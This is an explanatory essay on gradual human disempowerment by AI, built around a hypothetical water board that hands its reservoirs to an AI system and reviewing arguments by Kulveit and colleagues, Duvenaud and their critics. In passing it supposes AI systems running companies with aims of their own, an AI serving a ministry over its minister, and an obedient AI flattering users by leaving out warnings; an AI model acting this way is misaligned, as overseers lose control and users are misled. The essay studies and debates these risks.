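Suppose the farmers of a dry region elect a board to manage their water, and every few years a drought ruins some of them. The board hands its work to an AI system that forecasts the season, fills the reservoirs early, tells each farm what to plant and pays out automatically when crops fail. No farm goes bankrupt again. But the farmers never see the plans the system rejected, and a farmer who plants something else loses her water. When the farmers elect a new board to change the policy, nobody remembers how to run the reservoirs without the system. The farmers are safer than ever, but they have lost all three parts of their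 agency.

In a recession, a system that automatically topped up incomes and directed bank loans might prevent mass unemployment but leave voters unable to choose between, say, lower inflation and more jobs. FitzRoy's storm warnings, by contrast, left captains free to decide whether to sail.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). A single number doesn't specify whose influence counts or which decisions people can still contest. The farmers might still recover their influence if they kept the right to switch the system off and had some engineers who stayed in practice.

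Some people would accept losing influence in exchange for better decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that shared human interests and decided better. That may be true of managing reservoirs, but it is harder to accept when people want different things, because somebody still has to decide whose interests the AI serves.

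### Who would be in control

The owners of AI are the most obvious candidates to gain influence. One critic argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income still goes to people, specifically the owners of capital. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so most would lose influence while a few gained it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes what this might look like in the United States. Elections continue, but AI systems run by large technology companies help parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the best benefits, and most are content because they are getting richer. A handful of people make the decisions about foreign policy and investment. If nobody could remove them, they would have decisive control without a coup.

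Officials might keep more power than owners, since they control the law and the police. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. An AI system might also serve the ministry that runs it rather than the minister. Similarly, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it.

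Duvenaud cited the decline of kings in an interview with Wiblin, but it is a poor example of a quiet loss of power, because Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to earlier ones.

The AI systems themselves might end up in control if owners and officials merely approved what the systems proposed. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one participant said he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and thought many chief executives did not understand most of what went on in theirs. Another replied that shareholders still receive the profits and can spend them as they like. Shareholders have not lost their money through ignorance alone. They might lose it if the AI systems running the companies had aims of their own, but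 the cause would then be misaligned AI, which is a different danger from gradual drift.

### Would people have enough protection?

People who no longer earned wages could own shares and have AI invest for them, and governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a warning about relying on ownership. The aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs, because it owned land and the new fortunes came from industry. Investors would likewise need to own the right assets during a very rapid change. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. People who lived entirely on investments and lost them could not rebuild their savings from wages, as workers can.

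The critic's main objection is that if AI reliably did what the few dozen people leading the most important AI companies and governments wanted, they could ask it whether they were losing control, and they would have every reason to act on the answer. The critic therefore thinks that if AI does what its users want, everybody losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a rough guess, but the reasoning behind it is good. However, the argument doesn't make it less likely that most people will lose influence, because those few dozen leaders might be happy with that.

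One answer from defenders of the argument, proposed in a discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, is a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that only follows people's wishes adds no wisdom of its own. If a chief executive asks how to raise this year's profits and dislikes lectures about the distant future, an obedient AI may not mention long-term consequences. Developers could build AI that warned its users anyway, but customers might prefer a more flattering product.

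A warning may also be useless to someone who cannot act on it alone. Suppose two rival companies each earn 10 if both keep people in charge of important decisions, and 7 if both hand them to AI. If only one hands them over, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. An honest adviser would have to tell each company that it will earn more by handing over, whatever its rival does, even though both will earn less if both do it than if neither does. Duvenaud grants that AI aligned with its users might help them avoid such traps, but he worries that competition on many levels will keep making this hard. The critic is more hopeful because there are few leading companies and countries, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach and monitor agreements.

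A participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that truly corrigible AI, which would help people notice and correct its mistakes, would solve the problem. That seems plausible when one owner has one system, but less clear for a ministry or a large company, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and keep up with faster systems. A farmer's delegate could question the water board's plan every day. Delegates would help most if the board had to answer them, and if their supplier did not also supply the board's AI. The paper also proposes taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and measuring how many large corporate decisions AI makes. But such rules cost money, so companies would try to avoid them, and countries that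 adopted them could fall behind countries that did not.

### Whether people would resist

A slow process gives people time to notice it. The critic expects institutions to understand the problem much better once it begins, and to have powerful AI to help them respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out strikes, protest movements, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives. He gives no probabilities, and historical comparisons cannot show that resistance would succeed, but he is right that societies seldom accept large losses quietly.

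People may resist less if they do not recognize their early losses of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of people and AI rather than with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, much important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If they do not, AI might worsen an existing failure more than it creates a new one. The post also discusses work by Subramanyam Sahoo, who describes a sequence in which people delegate decisions to AI because it is faster, lose the skills they no longer use, and so become less able to take the decisions back. The farmers could refuse the system fairly easily in its first year, but after twenty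 years they would first have to train people to run the reservoirs.
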